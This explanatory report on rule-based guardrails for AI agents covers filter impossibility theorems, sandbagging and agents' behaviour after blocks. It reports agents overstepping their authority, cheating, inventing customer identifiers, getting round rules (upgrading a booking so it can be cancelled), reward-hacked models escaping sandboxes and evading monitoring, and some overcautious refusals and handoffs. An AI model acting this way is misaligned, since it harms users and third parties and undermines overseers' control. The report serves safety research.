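Engineers can check code more thoroughly than prose because they can run the code or analyse its structure. But Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Glukhov and colleagues apply this theorem to filters that try to recognise programs, such as malware, by their behaviour. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but argue that checking the behaviour of programs is difficult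 in practice too.

Rice's theorem does not rule out a cautious checker that allows only programs it can prove safe. For example, a company could require agents to write in a restricted language with no commands for opening network connections. This would prevent any harm that requires opening a connection, but it would also block every legitimate program that needs the network. Tests can also catch specific errors, but only if someone has written a test for them.

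For summaries and advice, the available rules cover much less. Code can check that every figure in a summary appears in the original document, but not whether the figures were chosen fairly. Fixed templates prevent slanted wording by leaving little choice of words, which works for a cancellation notice but not for an analysis of three competing offers. That kind of work requires a learned judge, a human reader or a model that does the work honestly, all of which can make mistakes.

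### What the impossibility theorems assume

Two theoretical results about filters that look for harmful meaning in text seem to rule out any protection from outside the model. How far the results extend to rules about actions depends on their assumptions.

Glukhov and colleagues consider a filter that judges a model's output by its meaning. Their main theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The model can accurately rewrite its output in any reversible code that a user describes.
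- The user may know a code that the filter's designers do not.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden when the model writes it in a code that the recipient can read.

Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Any permitted text could stand for a forbidden one in some code. The filter can't rule out that the user has such a code, so by the third assumption it has to forbid the permitted text as well. The only filters consistent with the assumptions are therefore one that permits everything and one that forbids everything.

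The proof requires a model that follows complicated instructions without error, and the researchers note that existing models don't always do this. They also leave out filters that examine the model's internal workings, and they say the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a filter that considers the user's input and the model's output together.

Ball and colleagues study filters that use less computing power than the model they guard. They prove that for some models, no such filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method for hiding a message until someone has carried out a set number of calculations that must be done one after another. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and read the harmful request, but the filter does not.

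This result depends on the unproven but widely used assumption that such puzzles are secure. It also applies only to filters that run much faster than the model and lack full access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues consider these conditions realistic because a filter as powerful as the model would need to be aligned too. They acknowledge that the models in their proof behave in a contrived way. The theorem shows that prompt filtering fails for some possible models, but not how well it works for a particular one.

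They also prove a theorem about filtering outputs that applies even when the filter may use more time than the model. In the proof, they choose the definition of harm along with the model, and neither the model nor the filter can consult that definition while running. From these results they conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals".

That conclusion doesn't extend to rules such as the payment cap. The cap is defined in terms that ordinary code can check with one addition and one comparison, however powerful the model is. A secret code between the model and a user makes no difference, because the tool call goes to the payment software, which interprets `transfer(plumber, 180)` in a way the rule's author knows. The rule can also block a payment caused by a hidden instruction without finding the instruction.

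The theorems are more relevant when a tool call sends free text to a person or another model, as with email, code and advice. An approved email can contain a message that only its recipient understands, just as the earlier reply "Tuesday" revealed that Acme was a customer.

Ball and colleagues argue that good judgement has to be part of the model itself, whereas Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security and propose measures that resemble a rule layer. One restricts outputs to a small set of approved templates that a company can check in advance, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date]". Another gives every user, model and tool a level of trust and lets a tool carry out instructions only from sources at its own level or higher. Glukhov and colleagues accept that both measures make the system less useful.

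### Omission and deliberate underperformance

An agent can also cause harm by not doing something. It may notice that the plumber's account number has changed and fail to warn the user, or it may do a job worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging when it is deliberate. As Ray's theorem implies, a gate can't force the agent to act.

The formula *q* × *m* leaves out this harm because *q* counts only proposals. If *o* is the share of tasks in which the agent causes harm through an omission, and no task counts under both headings, then

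harm rate = *q* × *m* + *o*.

Suppose *q* is 10% and *o* is 3%. Perfect rules would reduce *m* to zero, but the harm rate would still be 3%. If worse training raised *o* to 8%, the harm rate would rise to 8%, and better rules about which actions to block would not lower it.

Sandbagging is difficult to detect even with a complete record. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find duplicates among 200 invoices that contain ten, and it reports only six. A less capable model, a careless one and one that is holding back could all produce the same tool calls and report. Neither a rule nor a learned judge could then use the record to tell which model produced it.

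As with unconfirmed payments, a company can block later actions until the assistant has performed a duty. For example, it can stop the assistant from closing the month's accounts before entering a verdict for every invoice, though a verdict may still be wrong.

The company can also measure performance by adding known errors. If it adds 20 duplicate invoices and the assistant finds 12, the estimated detection rate is 60%. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The test can show that the work is poor, but not whether the model could have done better. It also overestimates the detection rate if the model recognises the added invoices and checks them more carefully than the rest.

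### Permissions wider than the agent's authority

An agent's permissions are the actions the system technically allows, while its authority covers only what the user or the company meant it to do. When its permissions are wider than its authority, the agent can do something nobody authorised without breaking a rule or bypassing a control.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents in a cybersecurity exercise had taken unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. Agents took 19 such actions across 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer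 rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse. Because the agents did not break out of their test environment, Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure. He contrasts it with a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it, as OpenAI's agents did in a separate incident.

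The case is also evidence against relying on safety training where there are no rules. The agents had no specific instructions against deceiving people or misusing the open internet, and their alignment training did not prevent this behaviour in these runs. According to AISI, it had previously been unclear whether models with such training needed those instructions.

The figures don't show how often this would happen elsewhere. AISI used model configurations that are not commercially available, and some runs had a faulty task description that led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. It is also unclear when the agents understood that their actions affected the real world and to what extent they believed the scenario was fictional.

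Rules can narrow permissions of this kind. AISI is adding detailed network controls to these exercises, and monitoring that can block actions during a run. For instance, a rule could let agents download the tools they need for the exercise from approved sites, but not post messages or upload files.

The principle of least privilege also calls for limits on each request. If a user asks the assistant to pay the plumber 180 dollars, a cap of 500 dollars per recipient still allows a payment of 400 dollars to the electrician. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a certificate for each request, which a fallible classifier helps to write and which can only reduce permissions. If *S* is the set of calls that the company's fixed rules allow and *C* is the set that the certificate allows, the agent may make only the calls in

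*S* ∩ *C*.

This set is never larger than *S*, so a mistake in the certificate can't give the agent permissions that the company has withheld. But if the certificate says "pay suppliers" instead of "pay the plumber 180 dollars", the payment to the electrician goes through. The system can therefore guarantee that the agent stays within the company's fixed limits, but whether the agent follows the user's request depends on how accurately the certificate describes it. Bhushan recommends a similar restriction when agents delegate tasks, so that no agent receives more authority than the one delegating to it.

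Narrower permissions do not remove an agent's reason for overstepping. AISI attributes the overstepping partly to persistence, because the agents kept looking for other routes when the task was difficult. Blocking an action can make the task even harder.

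## What the agent does after it is blocked

A blocked agent still has a task to finish. An assistant that can't send the plumber 600 dollars might stop, ask the user what to do, pay 500 dollars today and the rest tomorrow, or get around the cap by splitting the payment between the plumber's two accounts. Its choice depends on its abilities and its alignment, which is another reason the miss rate *m* depends on the model as well as the rules.

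### Why recordings without blocking mislead

Ray proves that, in general, a company can't test its rules on recordings of an agent that ran without them. The company could work out which actions the rules would have blocked and count the harm from those actions as prevented, but the recordings don't show what the agent would have done after a block. Ray describes two agents that behave identically until they are blocked. One then ends the task safely, while the other proposes a new violation. Their recordings without rules are the same, so the company can't use them to determine which agent it has.

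A small model in the same paper shows how large the error can be. The agent makes one proposal and, if the gate blocks it, a second one. A learned judge gives 40% of first proposals a high risk score, and 80% of those are harmful. Of the remaining 60%, 20% are harmful. Without a gate, harm occurs in

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44%

of cases. If the gate blocks every proposal with a high score, the recordings suggest that only the second term remains, which is 12%. But in Ray's model, 60% of the proposals that follow such a block are harmful too, and the judge gives them a low score. The actual figure is

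0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36%.

In Ray's made-up example, the gate prevents 8 percentage points of harm, while the estimate from the recordings was 32. He also tested real agents. In the AgentDojo runs described earlier, the gates were learned judges rather than rules, and the stricter judge stopped most prompt injections but also blocked most calls. Ray then repeated the 389 cases from the three environments where injections had worked, with and without each gate, and compared the outcomes case by case.

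| Judge | Attack succeeded only without the gate | Attack succeeded only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter (3 billion parameters) | 34 | 5 |
| More lenient (7 billion parameters) | 29 | 22 |

Ray explains the right-hand column by saying that blocking one call led the agent to take different steps, and an attack then succeeded. He takes this as proof that blocking changes later behaviour, which seems a bit strong because the agent's runs also vary when nothing is blocked. Without any gate, the same 389 cases produced 45 successful attacks on one occasion and 38 on another, so some of the attacks that succeeded only with a gate may be due to chance.

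Blocking can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the office-work environment, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter judge still blocked 85% of calls there, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

### Repeated attempts

If a blocked agent keeps trying, a low miss rate protects less than it seems to. Let *H* be the number of harmful attempts the agent makes during a task, and suppose that each gets through with probability *m*, independently of the others. The gate stops all of them with probability (1 − *m*)^*H*, so the probability that at least one gets through is

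1 − (1 − *m*)^*H*.

With *m* = 5% and *H* = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An agent that gives up after its first block would cause harm in only 5% of such tasks, so persistence alone multiplies the harm by nearly 13. To get back to 5%, the company would have to lower the miss rate per attempt to about 0.26%. A less aligned model can therefore do more harm both by proposing harmful actions in more tasks and by persisting after a block.

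The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a deterministic rule always gives the same verdict for the same call and recorded history. An agent that repeats one call 20 times therefore still has only a 5% chance of success. Trying different calls raises that chance. Suppose there are 100 ways to cause a particular harm and the rules miss five of them. An agent that tries 20 different ways at random has a 68% chance of finding a gap, slightly higher than the formula gives, because it never repeats an attempt. An agent that learns from each block should do better still. If the rules have no gaps, as with a correctly enforced payment cap, the chance is zero however many attempts the agent makes.

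An agent can sometimes get around a rule by changing the facts that the rule checks. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) describes an airline agent whose customer wanted to cancel two bookings. The airline allows cancellation only under certain conditions, one of which is a business-class ticket. The agent upgraded one booking to business class and then cancelled it. A rule that only looks up the ticket's class just before the cancellation would allow this. The case shows that a fairly small model, GPT-5.4-mini, can find such a workaround, but not that blocking causes agents to look for one, because no guardrail had blocked this agent.

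Limiting the number of attempts caps *H*. The rule-based checks in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) let the agent revise a faulty call a set number of times, then permanently block the call and alert a person with the full history of the attempts. With a limit of three attempts and a miss rate of 5%, the formula gives 14%. But the limit applies to a particular call, so an agent that switches to another tool may get a new set of attempts.

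### High interception, few safe completions

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used 2,970 runs on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, to measure how agents fare after a block. The runs used two small open models, GLM-4-9B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In the simplest set-up, the model's tool calls run immediately. In the others, the same model also plans each step and then acts as a verifier that approves or rejects the proposed action. After a rejection, the agent receives the verifier's criticism and can try again, with up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejects all three, the system carries out the last one anyway, though this happened only 28 times.

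The table compares the simplest set-up with one in which the verifier also had the company's safety rules.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed without a violation, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed without a violation, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
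| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

According to Sah and colleagues, the verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of the proposals that broke the rules. Yet nearly every retail task that GPT-OSS-20B completed still contained a violation, almost always an invented identifier. In one run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted the made-up details and gave the agent access to an account.

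That run had no verifier, so a block can't have prompted the invention. A verifier might not have caught it either, because it was instructed to approve every tool that searches for a customer. This may be why such a high interception rate came with so few safe completions. Ordinary code could catch such inventions by rejecting any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session, and Sah and colleagues propose a check of this kind.

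The study also concludes that agents rarely recover from a block, with recovery rates from 21% down to almost zero. It counts a recovery when an agent completes a task after at least one intervention. But GPT-OSS-20B completed only about 22% of tasks without a verifier, so a recovery rate of 21% is close to its normal performance. Across all runs with a verifier, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when the verifier rejected nothing and 18.7% when it rejected something. The lowest recovery rates also come from little data, in one case only three rejections. These results are stronger evidence that weak models fail at these tasks than that blocking causes the failures.

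The expense is clearer. Planning and verification together used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the simplest set-up.

### When a block rescues the task

Hong and colleagues found that their agents completed at least as many tasks with rules as without. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found a larger gain and investigated where it came from. They wrote four rules for the τ²-Bench airline agent. Before the agent changes a booking, the rules check the airline's database and either allow the change or return a reason for rejecting it. These rules raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a second experiment with 15 new runs per task, the success rate was 30.8% without the rules and 43.1% with them.

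The gain arises because the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without any error message. Once the agent cancels a booking it should have left alone, the database ends up in the wrong state and the task fails. A block prevents the change. In one task, the customer tells a false story to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the rules, and in at most one of 16 without them. When the right outcome is to leave the booking unchanged, the agent doesn't have to find another route, and blocking the change is most of what the task requires.

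When the agent needs a different approach, the rules can't provide one. In another task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly ran into the same block and failed all five runs.

Nearly all of the improvement came from one rule, which checks whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. It blocked 161 calls, none of which appear in the correct solution. The rule on baggage allowances blocked 42 calls, 40 of which the correct solution required. Dropping that rule from a slightly larger set of rules raised the success rate by 3 points. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested their rules on the same tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

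The benefit disappears if the tools already refuse forbidden changes. On eight retail tasks with such tools, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop was partly caused by a programming error that made one rule keep blocking calls the agent had already corrected.

### What the agent learns from a block

Reddy and colleagues note that their rejection messages, and not just the blocks, may have helped the agent. Sankar and colleagues tested this by comparing bare refusals with refusals that give feedback, using the same rules and five models.

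| | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that the agent later carried out properly | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

With feedback, agents clearly repeated blocked calls less often. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, made 1.9 blocked calls per refused action without feedback and 1.4 with it. Agents also completed more tasks with feedback, but that increase could be due to chance. Even with feedback, they rarely went on to carry out a refused action properly. That isn't always a failure, because the policy forbids some actions whatever the agent does first.

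An explanation can also be useless if the agent can't act on it. *MENTOR* (2026) reports a case in which a learned judge blocked 50 calls in a row, each time on the grounds that the agent first had to ask the user for confirmation. The MENTOR system instead proposes a specific tool call it would allow, either a missing preliminary step or a corrected version of the blocked call. For example, if a user asks for a business-class seat on a short flight for which the travel policy covers only economy, a corrected call would book an economy seat.

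Other systems leave more to the agent. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives a message that a guardrail has flagged its call and that it can either refuse the task or propose a revised call, which the guardrail will check again. The message doesn't indicate how serious the problem is, and the agent has to decide from its own reading of the feedback and the user's intent. Whether it drops a harmful request or only rephrases it can therefore depend on how well aligned the model is.

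The same information that helps an honest agent comply can help a dishonest one evade the rules. A dishonest agent that reads "Recipient not on the approved list" could look for an approved recipient who will pass the data on, where an honest agent would ask the user. The experiments on feedback measured how well ordinary models serve customers, so they don't show how much a model with bad aims would gain from it. A company that doesn't trust its model could withhold the details and accept more repeated calls, or send blocked cases to a person.

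### Planning around the rules

Soteria, which He and colleagues built at Princeton and Snowflake, tries to avoid blocks by checking a plan before the agent calls any tool. For example, if a customer asks to cancel a booking, Soteria would check the plan against a policy that forbids cancellation once the customer has flown part of the trip.

1. A language model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan looks up the booking, checks how long ago the customer made it, and cancels it if that was within 24 hours.
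2. A program verifier examines every path through the plan. It finds one that reaches the cancellation without checking for flights already flown, and rejects the plan.
3. The model receives the error and repairs the plan. In the main experiments it has eight retries, after which the system continues with the best plan so far.
4. The agent carries out the task with the remaining steps of the plan in view. It may depart from the plan, but a separate monitor checks each call against the rules and blocks any violation.

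If the agent skips the check and tries to cancel, the monitor returns a message identifying the rule the call would break and the tool to use first. The plan shows what to do after that. It can also include steps that a gate can't enforce by blocking, such as reading a file back after writing it.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models and recorded no violations of its rules. The monitor blocks violations of those same rules, so this result mainly confirms that the monitor works. The researchers also corrected and added rules while reviewing the results. The effect on completed tasks is more informative. With Gemini 3 Flash and verified plans but no monitor, the agent completed 62% of the airline tasks, though only 38% without a violation. With the monitor on, it still completed 62%, all without violations. This suggests that the agent in this test usually found a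 permitted way to complete the task after being blocked.

On average, Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks without violations as the best alternatives. Part of that advantage comes from the scoring, which counts a completed task as a failure if the agent broke a rule. The advantage also shrank when the researchers repeated one comparison, running the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget. Soteria averaged 50.8%, while AgentSpec, the rule system described earlier, reached 48.0% without any planning, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Planning also adds to the cost. With Claude Opus 4.6, the average airline task cost 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without a guardrail.

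### Rule quality, task length and model strength

Differences in the quality of the checks explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Ray's stricter judge blocked most calls even where no attack was succeeding, so the agent often had no permitted way to do its work. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation rule blocked only calls that would have spoiled the task. A wrong block delays the agent and also pushes it away from a correct solution.

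In longer tasks, a block is more likely to combine with other problems. In Sah and colleagues' runs, agents that met both a rejection and a tool error completed only 7.7% of tasks, far fewer than agents that met only one of the two. Allowing more turns helped little in a separate retail test, where raising the limit from 15 to 30 increased success from 3.2% to 5.2% and raising it to 80 added nothing. Soteria also did less well on Toolathlon, a benchmark with long tasks involving files and documents. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of 43 tasks without a guardrail, mostly with violations, and 8 with Soteria.

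On the shorter customer-service tasks, stronger models generally gained more from Soteria. The figures below count every completed task, so the columns without a guardrail include tasks that involved violations.

| Model | Airline, no guardrail | Airline, Soteria | Retail, no guardrail | Retail, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.0% | 60.0% | 27.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 62.0% | 37.7% | 45.6% |
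| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 70.0% | 38.6% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 88.0% | 53.5% | 90.4% |

Not all of this comes from recovering after a block. Without a guardrail, Opus was often too cautious in the retail tasks and made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. In 23 tasks it handed the customer over to a human instead. Soteria's plans specified when to act, and with them Opus made the change every time it was required.

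All four models ended up with zero violations of the listed rules, but GPT-5.4-mini completed about a third of the retail tasks, while Opus completed nine tenths. A company that buys the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini and relies on rules can get the same protection against those violations, but its customers will get much less done.

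## What safety training adds, and where it fails

Soteria's result of zero violations covered only the rules its developers had written. Safety training can make harmful proposals rarer even in situations that no rule mentions, but it doesn't do this reliably. In several incidents from 2026, safety-trained models attacked real computer systems.

### Situations that nobody listed

According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, an unreleased Anthropic model in one of those incidents was attacking what it took to be a test system in a cybersecurity exercise, and stopped when it recognised that the target was a real organisation. Anthropic had run the models in these exercises without its usual classifiers and monitoring against misuse, but with their safety training intact, so the decision to stop probably came from the model itself. A rule could have prevented the attack only if someone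 had listed which addresses belonged to the exercise. Anthropic called the case encouraging but said more testing was needed, and in several other cases the models carried on.

Training can also make a model's response depend on who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The extra refusals cover dual-use knowledge, which helps both defenders and attackers. A fixed rule could block those users from certain tools, but it couldn't distinguish a harmless question from a dangerous one on the same subject.

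Safety training affects everything the model writes, including emails, summaries and advice that pass a check on recipients and amounts. It can also reduce the harm a model causes by failing to act or leaving out information.

Safety training can have a large effect. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of the system card (the safety report a company publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview failed one test 0.8% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. To make up for that difference, a company that kept the older model would need rules with a miss rate about 31 times lower. But when testers supplied the beginning of the model's response, Mythos Preview still acted destructively in 18% to 25% of cases, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6, which is only about a twofold improvement. Mythos Preview is also more capable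 than the older models, so safety training may not account for all of either gain.

### How often current models overstep

In July 2026, AISI published results from cybersecurity exercises in which each task had clear rules and an intended solution. The Decoder reports how often agents cheated by using shortcuts, workarounds or actions the rules prohibited.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
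| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, chance could explain the differences between the three OpenAI models. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary office work, because such exercises reward agents for finding ways around obstacles. Mythos Preview's 7.8% is about ten times its failure rate in the test of reckless actions, so the unsafe proposal rate *q* depends heavily on the task as well as the model.

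Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in one comparison and worse in another. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. However, AISI found in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they depend on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

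Both results can be correct, because they measure different behaviour. Completing an attack also takes skill, and Astra is much better at cyberattacks than Sol, so part of the difference AISI found may reflect ability rather than willingness. OpenAI maintains that Astra is less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions. A company estimating how much its rules have to catch can't take *q* from either test unless its tasks resemble the ones in that test.

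AISI ran Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so the 29.2% result is for the model, not the product with its outside safeguards. The WASP prompt injection tests covered agents with and without outside safeguards. With Prudentia's rules on, the choice of model did not affect the result.

### No guarantee from testing

Testing can show that a model rarely misbehaves but not that it never will. If the true rate of harmful proposals is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent test runs is

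(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To be 95% confident that an agent proposes harmful actions in fewer than 0.1% of runs, a company needs about 3,000 test runs with no harmful proposals. The result applies only to situations like the ones in the test. The payment cap doesn't depend on such tests, because an engineer can check its code.

Anthropic's July incidents show how a model can fail outside the situations its developers tested. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning. The models had been told that their environment was simulated, and when they came across evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it so that they could keep believing this. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions on the real internet to solve a narrow task. The instructions made both failures more likely by wrongly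 telling Claude that it had no internet access.

Training can teach a model to misbehave. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in simulated environments and receives a reward for success. If an environment has a flaw, the model may get the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including opportunities for reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings.

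To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked other systems, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. The same model did not misbehave to that degree before this training, and neither did the publicly available models that Anthropic tested. A model that tries to get around monitoring may raise both *q* and the rules' miss rate *m*.

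### Fine-tuning for agent tasks

Companies that buy a well-trained model often fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own tasks. This can accidentally weaken the model's safety training. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on harmless examples of agents writing code, then gave the models harmful coding tasks.

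| Model | Harmful tasks carried out, before | After | Harmful tasks refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.4% | 66.1% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 63.3% | 72.4% | 13.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 86.0% | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.1% | 42.0% | 40.1% | 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.2% | 77.8% | 19.9% | 3.2% |

Fine-tuning also made most of the agents better at harmless tasks, so some of the increase in harm came from greater skill. The drop in refusals is clearer evidence that the models had become less aligned.

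In a separate web-browsing experiment, all three open models carried out more harmful tasks after fine-tuning, but only Llama refused fewer of them. Qwen went from carrying out 14.3% of the harmful tasks to 57.1%, even though its refusals rose from 3.2% to 12.7%. Fine-tuning had apparently made Qwen better at completing harmful tasks without making it less likely to refuse them. All these models are old by current standards, and their refusal rates were low before fine-tuning, so the figures don't show how much safety current models would lose.

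Hahm and colleagues also tested whether outside guard models, which are learned rather than rule-based, could make up for the refusals lost to fine-tuning. WildGuard, a model that classifies requests and responses as harmful or harmless, raised the fine-tuned Gemini agent's refusal rate from 3.2% to 26.9%, compared with 19.9% before fine-tuning. It raised Llama's rate from 2.6% to 12.2%, compared with 15.2% before fine-tuning. WildGuard thus made up for most or all of the lost refusals, and neither agent completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks. But both agents had refused few harmful tasks even before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned Gemini agent with WildGuard still failed to refuse nearly three quarters of them.

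The researchers got better results with PING, which adds a short phrase to the start of the model's response to make a refusal more likely. For Gemini, they had to add the phrase to the user's request instead. PING alone raised refusals to 35.6% for Llama and 69.5% for Gemini, and adding WildGuard raised them to 39.1% and 80.8%. Measurements inside the fine-tuned Llama agent suggest that PING works because the model still represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones, even though this difference no longer led it to refuse.

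### Safe answers and unsafe tool calls

A model that gives safe answers in a chat may still make unsafe tool calls. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) scored four models' written answers on eight qualities, including safety, reliability and privacy, then gave the same models 400 scenarios with tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 had a smaller share of written answers below the acceptable score than its predecessor, GPT-5.2 (9.4% compared with 17.0%), but it made unsafe tool calls at more than twice the rate (16.8% compared with 8.0%).

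The two tests measured different things, which weakens the reversal as evidence. The score for written answers also covered qualities such as inclusivity and transparency, and very few answers failed on safety. Verma and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.3 was more likely to use tools in general because OpenAI designed it for coding agents. Still, a company that chose between these models by their written answers would have picked the one with twice the rate of unsafe calls.

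The agents almost never refused in words while still taking an unsafe action. This happened once in 1,600 runs without a guardrail, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to loosen the permissions on a password file but called the tool with a slightly stricter setting that was still inappropriate. In the other unsafe runs, the agent didn't refuse, so checking the text for refusals would not have helped.

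Verma and colleagues ran each model with and without their own guardrail, a learned judge. One version checked the agent's text before letting the agent use tools, and another checked each proposed tool call.

| Model | Unsafe calls, no guardrail | Text check | Tool-call check | Share of unsafe calls left by the tool-call check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 65% |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.8% | 14.0% | 13.2% | 79% |
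| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.0% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.6% | 8.8% | 5.6% | 58% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude started with the same rate of unsafe calls, but the text check left 7.2% for GPT-5.2 and 2.4% for Claude. Two models with the same *q* can therefore have different harm rates behind the same guardrail. Verma and colleagues attribute Claude's result to its training, because when Claude refuses in text, it tends not to make the tool call either. That can't be the whole explanation, since a call that Claude never makes doesn't need a check. Each model also made few unsafe calls, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

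The last column is an estimate of *m*. To bring GPT-5.3 down to GPT-5.2's 5.2%, the tool-call check would have had to cut GPT-5.3's unsafe calls to 31% of their original number. It cut them only to 79%. The check was less effective for GPT-5.3, which had the highest rate of unsafe calls.

### How much better the rules would have to be

Suppose a well-trained model proposes a harmful action in 0.1% of tasks, and the rules miss 13.4% of such proposals, which is within the range that Yang measured for his text-matching rules. The harm rate is

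0.1% × 13.4% = 0.0134%,

or about 13 harmful actions in 100,000 tasks. If the company switches to a model that proposes harmful actions in 10% of tasks and nothing else changes, the number rises to 1,340. To get back to 13, the miss rate has to fall to

0.0134% ÷ 10% = 0.134%.

The rules would then have to catch 99.866% of harmful proposals instead of 86.6%.

Whether that is possible depends on which harmful actions the rules miss. Suppose they miss 134 of every 1,000 harmful proposals. An engineer could write rules for 100 of these, but the other 34 are misleading statements in emails to approved recipients, which code can't recognise. Covering all 100 would only lower the miss rate to 3.4%, and the new model would cause about 25 times as much harm as the old one.

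But if all of the new model's additional harmful proposals are payments above the cap, the miss rate falls to 0.134% without any new rules.

A company that relies on sampling also needs much more evidence to show the lower miss rate. To be 95% confident that *m* is below 13.4%, it needs about 21 harmful proposals with no misses. To be equally confident that *m* is below 0.134%, it needs about 2,200 with no misses, and those proposals have to come from the new model.

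The studies by Yu, Hong, Hahm and their colleagues don't isolate how far fixed rules can make up for a loss of safety training alone. An experiment could measure this by running two versions of one model, one with more safety training than the other, with and without the same rules. Yu and colleagues came close when they applied the same airline rules to Gemma and Llama, but those models also differ in ability, as do GPT-4o and GPT-5, which Hong and colleagues compared. Hahm and colleagues did change the alignment of a single model, but the fine-tuning also changed its skill, and their outside guards were learned judges rather than fixed rules.

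### Which protections failed in 2026

The incidents AI companies disclosed in 2026 involved failures of both training and external limits. In Anthropic's July cases, the models had internet access because an outside evaluator had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on that setup as its only layer of defence. The two alignment failures then allowed the models to misuse the access.

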